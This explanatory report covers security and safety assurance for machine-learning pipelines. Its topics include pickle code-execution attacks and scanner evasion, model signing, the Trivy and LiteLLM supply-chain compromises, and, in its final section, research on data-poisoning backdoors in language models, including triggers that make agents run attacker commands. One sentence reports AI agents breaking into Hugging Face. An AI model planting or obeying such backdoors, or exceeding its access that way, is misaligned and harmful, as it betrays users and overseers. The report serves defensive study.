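# Privacy-enhancing technologies, secure pipelines and verification for machine-learning components in safety-critical systems

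## The machine-learning pipeline and the standard set by safety engineering

A machine-learning component is software whose behaviour comes from examples. Engineers choose a model with many adjustable values, called weights, and a training program tunes the weights until the model's outputs fit a set of data. Engineers usually automate and repeat this process with an MLOps (machine-learning operations) pipeline, which takes data through training, evaluation, packaging and deployment, monitors the component in service and retrains it when needed. An artefact is any file the pipeline uses or produces, such as a dataset, a set of weights or a container image (a program bundled with everything it needs to run).

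When a machine-learning component goes into a car or a medical device, security engineers protect its pipeline with signatures, encryption and cryptographic proofs. Safety engineers follow a long-established procedure to determine whether the finished system will hurt anyone. The two kinds of work overlap less than their vocabulary suggests, and a pedestrian detector for a road vehicle shows how they differ. The detector takes camera images and returns a box around each person. Other software predicts where the people are going and decides whether to brake.

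### The detector in the pipeline

The detector's pipeline starts with a collection of street images. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar detector through a pipeline and lists the threats at each point. It uses CityPersons, a public dataset from 27 cities in Germany with 2,975 training images and 500 validation images, in which annotators drew a box around each pedestrian. Someone who steals raw images like these gets pictures of identifiable passers-by, and an attacker with write access can add images or move boxes.

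Labels can also be wrong without any attacker. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) compared the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, with new high-quality ones and found at least 18% missing or inaccurate. Its semi-automatic method for finding such errors missed up to 66% of them. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) counted 17,371 missing boxes, 5,533 misplaced boxes and 829 boxes with the wrong class in KITTI's training images. Missing boxes are a problem because training then rewards the model for treating a visible object as background.

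Training turns the images into weights, which are themselves worth stealing. It often starts from someone else's model. The detector that Zhang and colleagues studied builds on pretrained image and text encoders, and in their threat analysis an outside supplier could introduce a model with a hidden malicious behaviour. They also tested poisoned labels by moving the centre of a pedestrian's label, with a probability of 10%, onto another object, such as a tree or a street light. The detector's miss rate rose from 9.9% to 21.7%. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians the detector fails to find, averaged over nine sensitivity settings that range from one false detection per hundred images to one per image. A badly chosen setting can do comparable damage. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the strength of one of their defences, the miss rate at the end of training was 23.65%, compared with 11.3%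 for a model with no defence.

Evaluation decides whether the detector is good enough to release. An attacker at this stage would alter the results or the pass mark, or learn about the model from the validation outputs. A more common danger is that readers assume a score covers more than it does. The 9.9% miss rate covers only pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall with less than 35% of the body hidden. The same model missed 39.8% of heavily hidden pedestrians, a group that includes a child stepping out between parked cars. If the evaluation labels have gaps like KITTI's, the score is also inaccurate, because a pedestrian the annotators overlooked is not counted as a miss when the detector misses her and is counted as a false detection when it finds her.

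Packaging bundles the weights with libraries and conversion code. In *Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps*, Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta (2024) identified 15 risks and 27 recommended practices from the literature. The risks include vulnerable tools and dependencies, and third-party models that nobody has tested for security. A flaw in one widely reused container image spreads to every image that developers build on top of it. The review covers 13 articles, 12 of them blog posts and similar material from practitioners, so it is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how often these problems occur. A packager can also ship outdated weights by mistake, or image-resizing code that differs from the code used in training.

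Deployment puts the model's weights in a vehicle, where the owner and anyone who borrows it can physically access them. Attackers can now feed the detector altered inputs. In the *SecMLOps* experiments, a single-step attack raised the miss rate to 35.6%. This attack shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. Deployment also exposes the detector to real conditions, which may lie outside its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. A detector that has only ever processed German streets may do worse on a desert highway at night, even if nobody has tampered with its files.

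Monitoring then sends logs and footage back to the developer, which creates a new store of sensitive images. Calefato and colleagues list failure to notice a drop in performance as a risk. For a detector this is hard to avoid, because nobody in the car is labelling the images, and a missed pedestrian does not show up in the logs unless the driver brakes suddenly or there is a collision. Retraining adds new images and labels, so all the earlier faults can occur again, and the evidence that engineers gathered about the old weights does not automatically hold for the new ones.

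### Privacy-enhancing technologies

A privacy-enhancing technology (PET) is a technique that limits what a computation reveals about the data or the model it uses. PETs differ in what they protect, and the detector has four things that might need protection.

Some privacy-enhancing technologies protect the training records, here the people in the street images. Differential privacy adds calibrated noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the result. Federated learning leaves the images with the car or company that collected them and gathers only updates to the model. Other technologies protect the inputs in use, which are the images the detector is processing. If a remote server runs the model, homomorphic encryption lets the server compute on encrypted images, and secure multi-party computation splits each image into shares among several machines, none of which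 can read it alone.

The model weights can get similar protection. Encryption, secret sharing and trusted execution environments can all hide them from the party that runs the computation. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off region of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The last thing to protect is the integrity of the computation, meaning that the stated program really ran on the stated weights and image. Hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement of what software it is running. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that an output came from a particular computation, and it counts as a PET because it does this without disclosing the weights. An ordinary digital signature hides nothing and so falls outside the definition, as does provenance, the signed record of which inputs and which process produced an artefact.

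All of these guarantees hold only under a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker can see and do. Proofs also depend on soundness. A proof system is sound if it accepts a false statement with at most negligible probability. A verifier, a program that checks properties of a model, is sound if every property it reports as proved is true.

### Safety and security, verification and validation

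None of the properties in that list concerns pedestrians. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish safety, which concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, from security, which concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. Security matters to safety because an attacker who poisons the detector endangers people on the road. They cite a British government slogan to that effect, "if it's not secure it's not safe". However, a secure system can still be unsafe.

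The two can even conflict. Zhang and colleagues' full set of defences cut the miss rate under poisoning from 21.7% to 12.8%, but raised it from 9.9% to 11.4% when there was no attack. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen, which a benchmark cannot determine. Traditional aviation practice separates the two subjects in its definitions. The aircraft certification glossary from the training firm Sassofia (2023) counts bird strikes, lightning and cabin fires as external events but excludes sabotage.

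Verification shows that an implementation meets its specification, while validation shows that the specification is right for the real use. Cryptographic checks on a pipeline closely resemble verification because they compare what happened with what somebody said should happen.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows that the difference can have fatal consequences. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's data. A test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions,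 so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane. The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, though it could predict a crossing for someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian. The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then suppressed braking for one second as a precaution against false alarms, and it did not allow emergency braking merely to reduce the severity of an unavoidable collision.

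The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. According to Fortune (2019), the investigators' documents stated that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." The car had time to stop, since it was 74 metres away at 3.9 seconds before impact and a simple calculation from the software's braking limits gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres. The NTSB also faulted the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone when her job was to intervene, and the company, which rarely checked on its operators.

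The car would have behaved the same way that evening even if it had carried every protection described above. Its developers could have trained the detector with differential privacy, signed the weights, run it on attested hardware, and supplied a proof with each output that those weights had produced it from that sensor data. All of these guarantees would have held. They also wouldn't correct a detector trained on labels that leave out a fifth of the pedestrians, because a signature on the dataset certifies the labels as they are, including the omissions.

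### From the environment to the assurance case

A procedure that starts earlier would have caught the fault. Bloomfield and Rushby describe, in simplified form, the eight steps engineers follow to build critical systems such as aircraft flight control. The examples from the detector are this report's own.

1. Engineers describe the environment: for an autopilot the aircraft, the weather and the ways in which sensors fail, and for the detector the roads, the light, the other traffic and the people, including people who cross where they should not.
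2. They write system requirements, which state the effects that the system should have on that environment and leave open how it achieves them.
3. Hazard analysis looks for hazards, states of the system that can lead to harm in its environment. A late detection at speed is one. So is a false detection that makes the car brake hard in front of a lorry.
4. Safety requirements constrain the system so as to deal with the hazards. They include tolerable failure rates and defence in depth, for example a rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
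5. Requirements validation checks that the safety requirements eliminate or reduce every hazard. Remedies bring hazards of their own (a fire-suppression system can fail, and Uber's one-second delay against false alarms was also a one-second delay against a real pedestrian), so the work repeats until it settles.
6. A system specification says how the system is to work.
7. Engineers build the system and verify it against the specification and the safety requirements, by analysis and testing beforehand or by monitors that check it as it runs.
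8. An assurance case, also called a safety case, brings the claims, the argument and the evidence together and supports the decision to let the system operate.

Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure at step 7 of this process, although the industry verifies its software mostly by code review, static analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. They trace the failures to step 5 and, through it, to the earlier steps. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, on which a flight-control function called MCAS contributed to two fatal crashes. The developers had not dealt with the likelihood and the hazards of a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor.

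The claim is sweeping, and the two authors give no accident-by-accident count to support it. It can only apply to accidents caused by an aircraft's systems, not by crews or weather. Even so, it should not reassure anyone who builds a pedestrian detector. Verification succeeds in aviation because engineers understand how conventional software works in every circumstance. They have no such understanding of a learned model, and nobody has managed to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Steps 6 and 7 therefore become hard too, and steps 1 to 5 stay just as hard.

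*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its lifecycle. The lifecycle requirement is demanding when a pipeline replaces the model's weights every few weeks. Developers have written safety cases for machine-learning components, including one for a pedestrian emergency-braking system that Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022).

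Bloomfield and Rushby want every such case to separate the measured claim from the useful one. "The detector missed 9.9% of the larger, mostly visible pedestrians in 500 images from German cities" is a measured claim. "The car will brake for people in its operational design domain" is the useful one, and inferring it from the measurement requires a theory that connects the two. Such theories exist for software testing, but Bloomfield and Rushby judge that they are largely missing for learned components, and that random testing, attack exercises and robustness checks deliver "very low confidence".

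### Integrity levels and the one-in-a-billion target

The more severe a failure would be, the stronger the case must be. Safety engineers express this as an integrity level, which sets how rigorous development must be. Industrial equipment has safety integrity levels (SIL), road vehicles have automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), and aviation has design assurance levels (DAL), which run from A, for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure would not affect safety. Sassofia's glossary defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

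Aviation also ties the severity of a failure to how rare it must be. US rules define the terms for rarity in words. The table gives slightly shortened versions of these definitions, taken from CustomsMobile's reprint of the rules.

| Failure condition | Required rarity | Meaning of the term | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | Should not occur in the total operational life of all aeroplanes of the type | A |
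| Hazardous | Extremely remote | Should not occur to each aeroplane in its life; may occur a few times across all aeroplanes of the type | B |
| Major | Remote | Should not occur to each aeroplane in its life; may occur several times across a number of aeroplanes of the type | C |
| Minor | May be probable | Likely to occur one or more times in the life of each aeroplane | D |

Regulators define these terms numerically as average probabilities per flight hour, which Sassofia (2024) describes as aids to engineering judgement. "Extremely improbable" means about 10⁻⁹, or one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how this figure was derived. Accident records suggested that aircraft systems caused about four accidents per ten million hours, on the assumption that they accounted for a tenth of all accidents. Regulators set the target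 at fewer than one per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹. The figure is therefore partly a convention, and it applies to a single failure condition, not the whole aircraft. Demonstrating it by flying would take far more hours than any test programme could complete.

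The detector's 9.9% miss rate is not directly comparable with this figure, because it counts pedestrians in selected still images, and successive images of the same person are far from independent. Converting to hourly rates still shows how far a benchmark is from a safety target. The undefended detector took 39 milliseconds per image on a data-centre processor, or about 92,000 images an hour. At one false detection per hundred images, the strictest setting in the benchmark, it would produce some 900 false detections an hour. Designers have to filter these out before they let a detector trigger the brakes, and a delay like Uber's is one way to do that.

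When a component cannot reach the target alone, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend changing the architecture around it. One option is to add a guard, a simpler component that engineers can assure strongly and that checks the main one as it runs. Another is to add an independently developed second system as a backup. This advice follows from treating safety as a property of the whole system in its surroundings, which is also why the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself. The Tempe car could have had such layers. Volvo had fitted it at the factory with a system to avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians, but the design switched that system off whenever Uber's software was under test. Uber had also removed the second human operator some time before the crash.

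## Signing, provenance and safe file formats for models

A team that builds a pedestrian detector usually starts from a pretrained model, often one from Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing models. A program has to unpack the model file before it can use the weights, and with one common file format, unpacking also runs any code that the file's author included. A malicious file can therefore steal passwords from the training server before the detector processes any images.

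### How loading a model can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk, and PyTorch, the main framework for developing models, uses it. A pickle file contains a sequence of short instructions, called opcodes, for rebuilding the saved object. When a program loads the file, a small interpreter inside Python executes the opcodes in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a list from which it takes the most recent item first.

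Some opcodes only create numbers or lists, but others can import and call almost any function on the machine. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple attack. The GLOBAL opcode imports a function named in the file, and the attacker names `posix.system`, which runs operating-system commands. Further opcodes put the attacker's command on the stack, and the REDUCE opcode calls the function with that command. The rest of the file can still rebuild a working model, so the victim may notice nothing.

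Blocking these opcodes altogether would break ordinary models. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library whose saved models call a function that reads the weights from another file. Experts have publicly warned about pickle since 2011, and researchers have found models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or give an attacker remote control of the machine.

### What safetensors removes

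Hugging Face released an alternative format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file has a header that gives the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights. The format has no opcodes for importing or calling functions, so loading a file cannot run the author's code unless the loading program has a bug. Kellas and colleagues note that the format has passed independent security audits.

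Safetensors does not check how a model behaves, so a safetensors file can hold the weights of a detector that an attacker has trained to ignore people in yellow jackets. Many models also need Python code that defines their layers, and that code can contain malware whatever format the weights use.

To measure how common pickle still is, Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories (the folders in which developers publish models) created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). The most popular of these models had 7.2 million downloads a month.

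Kellas and colleagues had found pickle files in about 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025. That figure and Qin and colleagues' 9% do not show a decline, because the earlier survey covered repositories of any age and the later one only new ones. Kellas and colleagues also identified pickle by file extension, while Qin and colleagues used scan results and loading tests. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) classed 59% of 22,834 model files as unsafe, but it counted NumPy and ONNX along with pickle.

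Old pickle files persist partly because their owners do not replace them. Hugging Face has a tool that converts a model to safetensors and sends the owner a request to add the new file. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), owners had not merged 83.5% of these requests. Owners who convert a model often keep the pickle version for older software.

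### What scanners and restricted loaders miss

A team that has to use a pickle file can scan it first. A scanner reads the opcodes without executing them and compares the functions they import with lists of dangerous or permitted ones. When Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, it flagged 177 of 706 benign models. Another scanner, Fickling, flagged almost every benign model it processed. An engineer who gets this many false alarms must either inspect each model by hand or ignore the warnings.

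Scanners also miss attacks. A scanner may search an archive differently from PyTorch and miss pickle instructions that PyTorch will execute. PickleScan, Fickling and a third scanner, ModelScan, could not scan any of the test files that exploited this difference.

Qin and colleagues also found a way to hide a function's name. Pickle lets a file refer to a function by a number, which Python looks up in a table. A malicious file can first change the table so that a harmless-looking number refers to a function that runs system commands. ModelScan missed every example of this attack, Fickling could not process them, and PickleScan detected them all.

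Their own scanner, DITTO, tracks the state of the stack and checks how the model uses each imported function. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and falsely flagged 0.7% of the 959 benign ones. DITTO's designers chose the attacks in the benchmark, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence about how well it would catch future attacks.

Restricted loaders block imports of any function outside an approved list. PyTorch has used one by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 repositories that offered only pickle models and found that 219 of them (15.4%) contained a model this loader would reject. Some developers respond by turning the protection off, and the text-processing library flair does so automatically when it loads its models.

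PickleBall, a loader built by Kellas and colleagues, uses each library's source code to generate a list of permitted functions for that library. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 benign ones. Qin and colleagues point out that 36 of the 51 benign models that failed to load were YOLO models, a popular family of object detectors, so a team building a pedestrian detector could easily run into this problem. An attacker may also be able to do damage by combining permitted functions.

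### Signing a model

A digital signature can show who made the weights and whether someone has replaced them since, which none of these defences can do. The signer computes it from the data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) notes that the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that deploys it, so the deploying team needs some way to check what it has received. Its specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), builds on Sigstore, an open-source signing project.

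1. **Hash every file.** A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with that digest.
2. **Build a manifest.** The tool lists every file with its digest. A model usually consists of several files, including weights, configuration and image-processing settings. The manifest stops an attacker from combining weights from one release with settings from another.
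3. **Sign the manifest.** One signature covers the whole list. A company can sign with its own key, and *model-signing 1.1.1*, a release of the software, also supports keys held in hardware devices. Sigstore offers "keyless" signing as well: the signer logs in with an existing account, Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for about ten minutes, and the tool discards the key after use. This leaves no long-lived signing key to steal.
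4. **Log the signature.** In keyless signing, Sigstore records the signature in a public log that allows additions but no silent changes. The entry shows that the signature dates from the certificate's short life. Owners can also search the log for signatures that they did not make.
5. **Check at deployment.** The deploying team's software checks the signature, hashes the model's files again and compares the results with the manifest. As the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show, the team must say whose signature it expects and which login provider vouches for that identity. Otherwise an attacker could sign a malicious model with an account of their own and pass.

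The tool stores the manifest and signature in one separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes this file as a signed envelope inside a Sigstore bundle. Signing adds little overhead, since the main work is reading and hashing the weights once.

A team that checks signatures does not have to trust the website that stores the model. OpenSSF's design would still expose a swapped file if an attacker took over the site. This danger is realistic because, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face that July.

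### One altered weight

Suppose that one weight in the signed detector is 0.5, and an attacker with access to the storage server changes it to 0.75. In the usual 32-bit format, the two numbers differ by a single bit. Changing that bit changes about half of the 256 bits in the file's SHA-256 digest, so the digest no longer matches the manifest and the check at deployment fails. Editing the manifest does not help, because the signature covers it and the attacker cannot sign a modified manifest under the expected identity.

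Now suppose the attacker controls the build server and changes the weight just before signing. The server hashes the altered file, puts the new digest in the manifest and signs the manifest under the company's identity. Sigstore logs the signature as usual. Every check at deployment passes, and the log entry looks like one for the expected release.

A company can make this attack harder by having the evaluation team sign the digest of the weights it tested, on a separate machine. Deployment software that requires both signatures will reject weights that someone changed after evaluation. This check will not catch changes made during training, because nobody knows in advance what each weight should be. A second team can verify conventional software by rebuilding it from source and comparing the results, but two training runs often produce different weights even from the same data and code.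 OpenSSF's *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* lists provenance and reproducibility among the open challenges for machine learning.

A valid signature shows that a particular identity signed these exact files and that nobody has altered them since, but it is not evidence that the model is fit for use. The detector that missed 39.8% of heavily hidden pedestrians could have a valid signature, and so could a detector trained on poisoned images.

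### Build provenance and the AI bill of materials

A signature alone also doesn't show how the signer produced the model. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording this. For the detector, SLSA provenance could be a signed statement that a certain build service produced weights with a given digest from a particular version of the training code, a dataset identified by its own digest and a named pretrained model.

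The deploying team can then set rules, such as accepting only weights that the company's training service produced from reviewed code. Such a rule would reject a model that an employee trained on a laptop or that an intruder uploaded with a stolen password. It would also reveal that a release used last year's dataset by mistake.

The value of a provenance record depends on the build service that writes it, and SLSA grades builds accordingly. Level 1 requires provenance to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key away from the build steps that developers define. This makes forgery much harder, but a fully compromised service can still generate false provenance. Hardware attestation can add evidence about what software the service was running. These checks do not detect poisoned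 images, because the provenance correctly records the digest of the poisoned dataset.

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a model. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion post by ralphbean on the model-signing project's site, lists training datasets, foundation models and software dependencies among the inventory's contents. The inventory is most useful when someone discovers a fault later. If a dataset turns out to have missing pedestrian labels, as KITTI did, a manufacturer can search its inventories for every detector that used the dataset. But suppliers write the inventories, so the search will miss any detector whose supplier left the dataset out.

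The signature, provenance and inventory should all refer to the same model, even after someone copies it from one website to another. ralphbean describes a layout in which each document contains the model's root hash, a single digest computed for the whole model. Tools for this are less advanced than those for signing. *Signing ML Artifacts* says the OMS library aims to add signed provenance in future releases.

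Adoption of signing has begun, but the evidence for it is limited. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped create the standard and so has an interest in reporting its success, says that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are "actively adopting" it. Signatures on a model website protect only the users who check them.

### The Trivy and LiteLLM compromises

Attackers can bypass the cryptography if they steal the credentials of someone entitled to publish. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) surveys attacks on machine-learning pipelines and classifies them using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It reports research by IBM's security team showing that attackers with valid credentials for widely used machine-learning platforms could poison training data and steal models. Because the survey includes deliberate tests as well as real incidents, it is better evidence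 of which attacks are possible than of how common they are.

Two linked compromises in March 2026 began with stolen credentials. Trivy is a free scanner for security flaws in software, and many projects run it automatically whenever they build a release. According to the maintainers' account, Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation in late February and stole a privileged access token. The maintainers replaced their credentials but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to make the project's own release system publish a malicious version. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on an add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service. The altered add-on stole credentials before running the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected.

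The US government's vulnerability record, NVD's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), adds that the maintainers did not revoke all their credentials at the same time, so the attackers could have used an old token to steal the new ones. On 26 March, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the compromise to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and set a deadline of 9 April for action. The copy of CISA's entry held by CIRCL (2026), a security response centre in Luxembourg, calls the flaw "embedded malicious code".

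LiteLLM, a Python package that gives programs a common interface to many companies' language models, ran the scanner Trivy in its release pipeline. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), say they believe that a malicious version of Trivy read the pipeline's publishing credentials during a scan. They name three causes: all the steps in the pipeline shared one environment, that environment held long-lived credentials, and the pipeline did not pin Trivy to a specific version.

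On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says early evidence suggested that they bypassed the project's build process and uploaded the files directly. The source code remained clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's time fits the download count better, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, and users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute.

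As with the compromised build server in the example of the altered weight, a signature on the Trivy release from the project's own release system would have been valid. Provenance could have exposed the LiteLLM packages, which apparently did not come from the official build, but only if LiteLLM had already been publishing provenance and users had rejected packages without it. Other controls, most of which the maintainers or PyPI now recommend, could have interrupted the attack at particular steps.

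| Step in the attack | Control | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers keep access to Trivy after the first clean-up | Revoke all credentials at the same time | Attackers cannot use old credentials to obtain new ones |
| LiteLLM's pipeline runs a malicious Trivy | Fix the exact version of Trivy by its hash | The pipeline keeps running the earlier code |
| Malicious Trivy reads LiteLLM's publishing credentials | Scan in a separate environment that holds no publishing credentials | The scanner finds no publishing credentials to steal |
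| Attackers publish on PyPI with stolen credentials | Replace permanent credentials with ones that soon expire | The credentials are useless by the time attackers try them |
| Users install the malicious LiteLLM | Fix dependencies by hash, or wait a few days before installing new versions | Users keep the earlier version |

The official LiteLLM container image was unaffected because its build used fixed versions of its dependencies. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically. A machine-learning team can also fix the version of a pretrained model by requesting an exact revision from the hosting website instead of the latest one.

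Pinning a package to a version number is weaker than pinning it to a hash, because an attacker with publishing rights could add a new file to an old version. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, which closes much of this gap. Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, says he knows of no case of attackers exploiting the gap.

PyPI issues short-lived credentials through Trusted Publishers, a system that accepts uploads from a release process the project has named in advance. LiteLLM adopted it after the attack. If attackers control that release process, as they did at Trivy, they can still publish, so PyPI recommends that a person approve each release.

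Waiting before installing new versions gives researchers time to find malware, but it also delays urgent security fixes. PyPI therefore advises developers to combine a waiting period with vulnerability scanning. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security updates by default. The scanner should also be pinned to a specific version and have restricted access, since LiteLLM's attackers appear to have entered through a vulnerability scanner.

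## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples a model trains on, which can happen even when the pipeline passes every signature and provenance check. The attacker only needs a way to get examples into the training set, such as publishing web pages that a company will later collect or working for a labelling contractor, and does not need access to the weights. In federated learning, the attacker can send poisoned model updates instead.

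### How poisoned examples change a model

Training slightly adjusts a model's weights to bring its output for each example closer to that example's label, whether or not the label is correct. If an attacker deletes the bounding boxes around randomly chosen pedestrians, the detector gets worse at finding pedestrians in general. When Zhang and colleagues moved about 10% of their pedestrian labels, the miss rate on ordinary test images more than doubled, so an evaluation team would have noticed.

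Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this general kind of damage in language models by comparing models trained on partly corrupted text with matching models trained on clean text. They used perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a passage. An ordinary test on clean passages could measure the damage. The relative increase in perplexity grew with *ε*, the corrupted share of the training text, roughly as *Cεᵃ*, where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and the length of training.

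A backdoor is harder to notice. Suppose the attacker deletes boxes only around people carrying a bag with a particular printed pattern, called the trigger. The poisoned images train the detector to ignore anyone carrying the pattern, while the clean images train it to detect everyone else as usual. If none of the 500 validation images contains the pattern, the miss rate can stay at 9.9%. More test images from the same streets would not reveal the backdoor, because the pattern does not appear there either. A trigger can also lie outside the input, in the hardware or software that runs the model.

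### The near-constant number of poisoned documents

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data. Large models look safer by that measure, since 0.1% of a huge text collection is more than most attackers could supply. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of them worked at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for data science and AI.

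The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. Each document contained a short normal passage, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, and was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger but behave normally otherwise. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

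To measure success, they had the models continue held-out passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase above 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest model.

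Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. They trained an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless behaviour, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a separate experiment, with a backdoor that switches the output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. According to Anthropic's summary, it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Anthropic also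 says that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any document into the dataset, because someone who can guarantee that one web page is included can make that page longer. Attackers may be able to overcome this difficulty. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset.

### Later tests of the result

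Later experiments support the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters, but not the figure of 250. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights, testing a backdoor that makes the model misuse software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only at about 1,000. Making the poisoned examples a larger share of the data did not help the attacker.

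Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour, in which a model that operates a computer runs a command of the attacker's choice when the trigger appears. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and did all later training on clean data. With a trigger that can occur naturally in users' requests, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. General benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, since poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% after pretraining and the clean one 58.3%. With only 250 poisoned documents, however, the attack failed in all five combinations of model and trigger they tried. They ran each combination only once, but the results suggest that the number of poisoned documents needed depends heavily on the behaviour.

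The effect of model size is also unsettled. Hu and colleagues' attack succeeded more often on larger models, with rates of 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% from the smallest of three sizes to the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the reverse for a subtler effect, a shift in which of two named entities a model prefers. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a backdoor that causes misclassification worked almost perfectly on models with 1 and 4 billion weights but only 2–15% of the time on one with 8 billion. However, the 8-billion-weight model was among the easiest to backdoor into complying with requests it should refuse.

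Clean training after an attack does not reliably remove a backdoor. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, barely changed Hu and colleagues' backdoor. But in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean DPO deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

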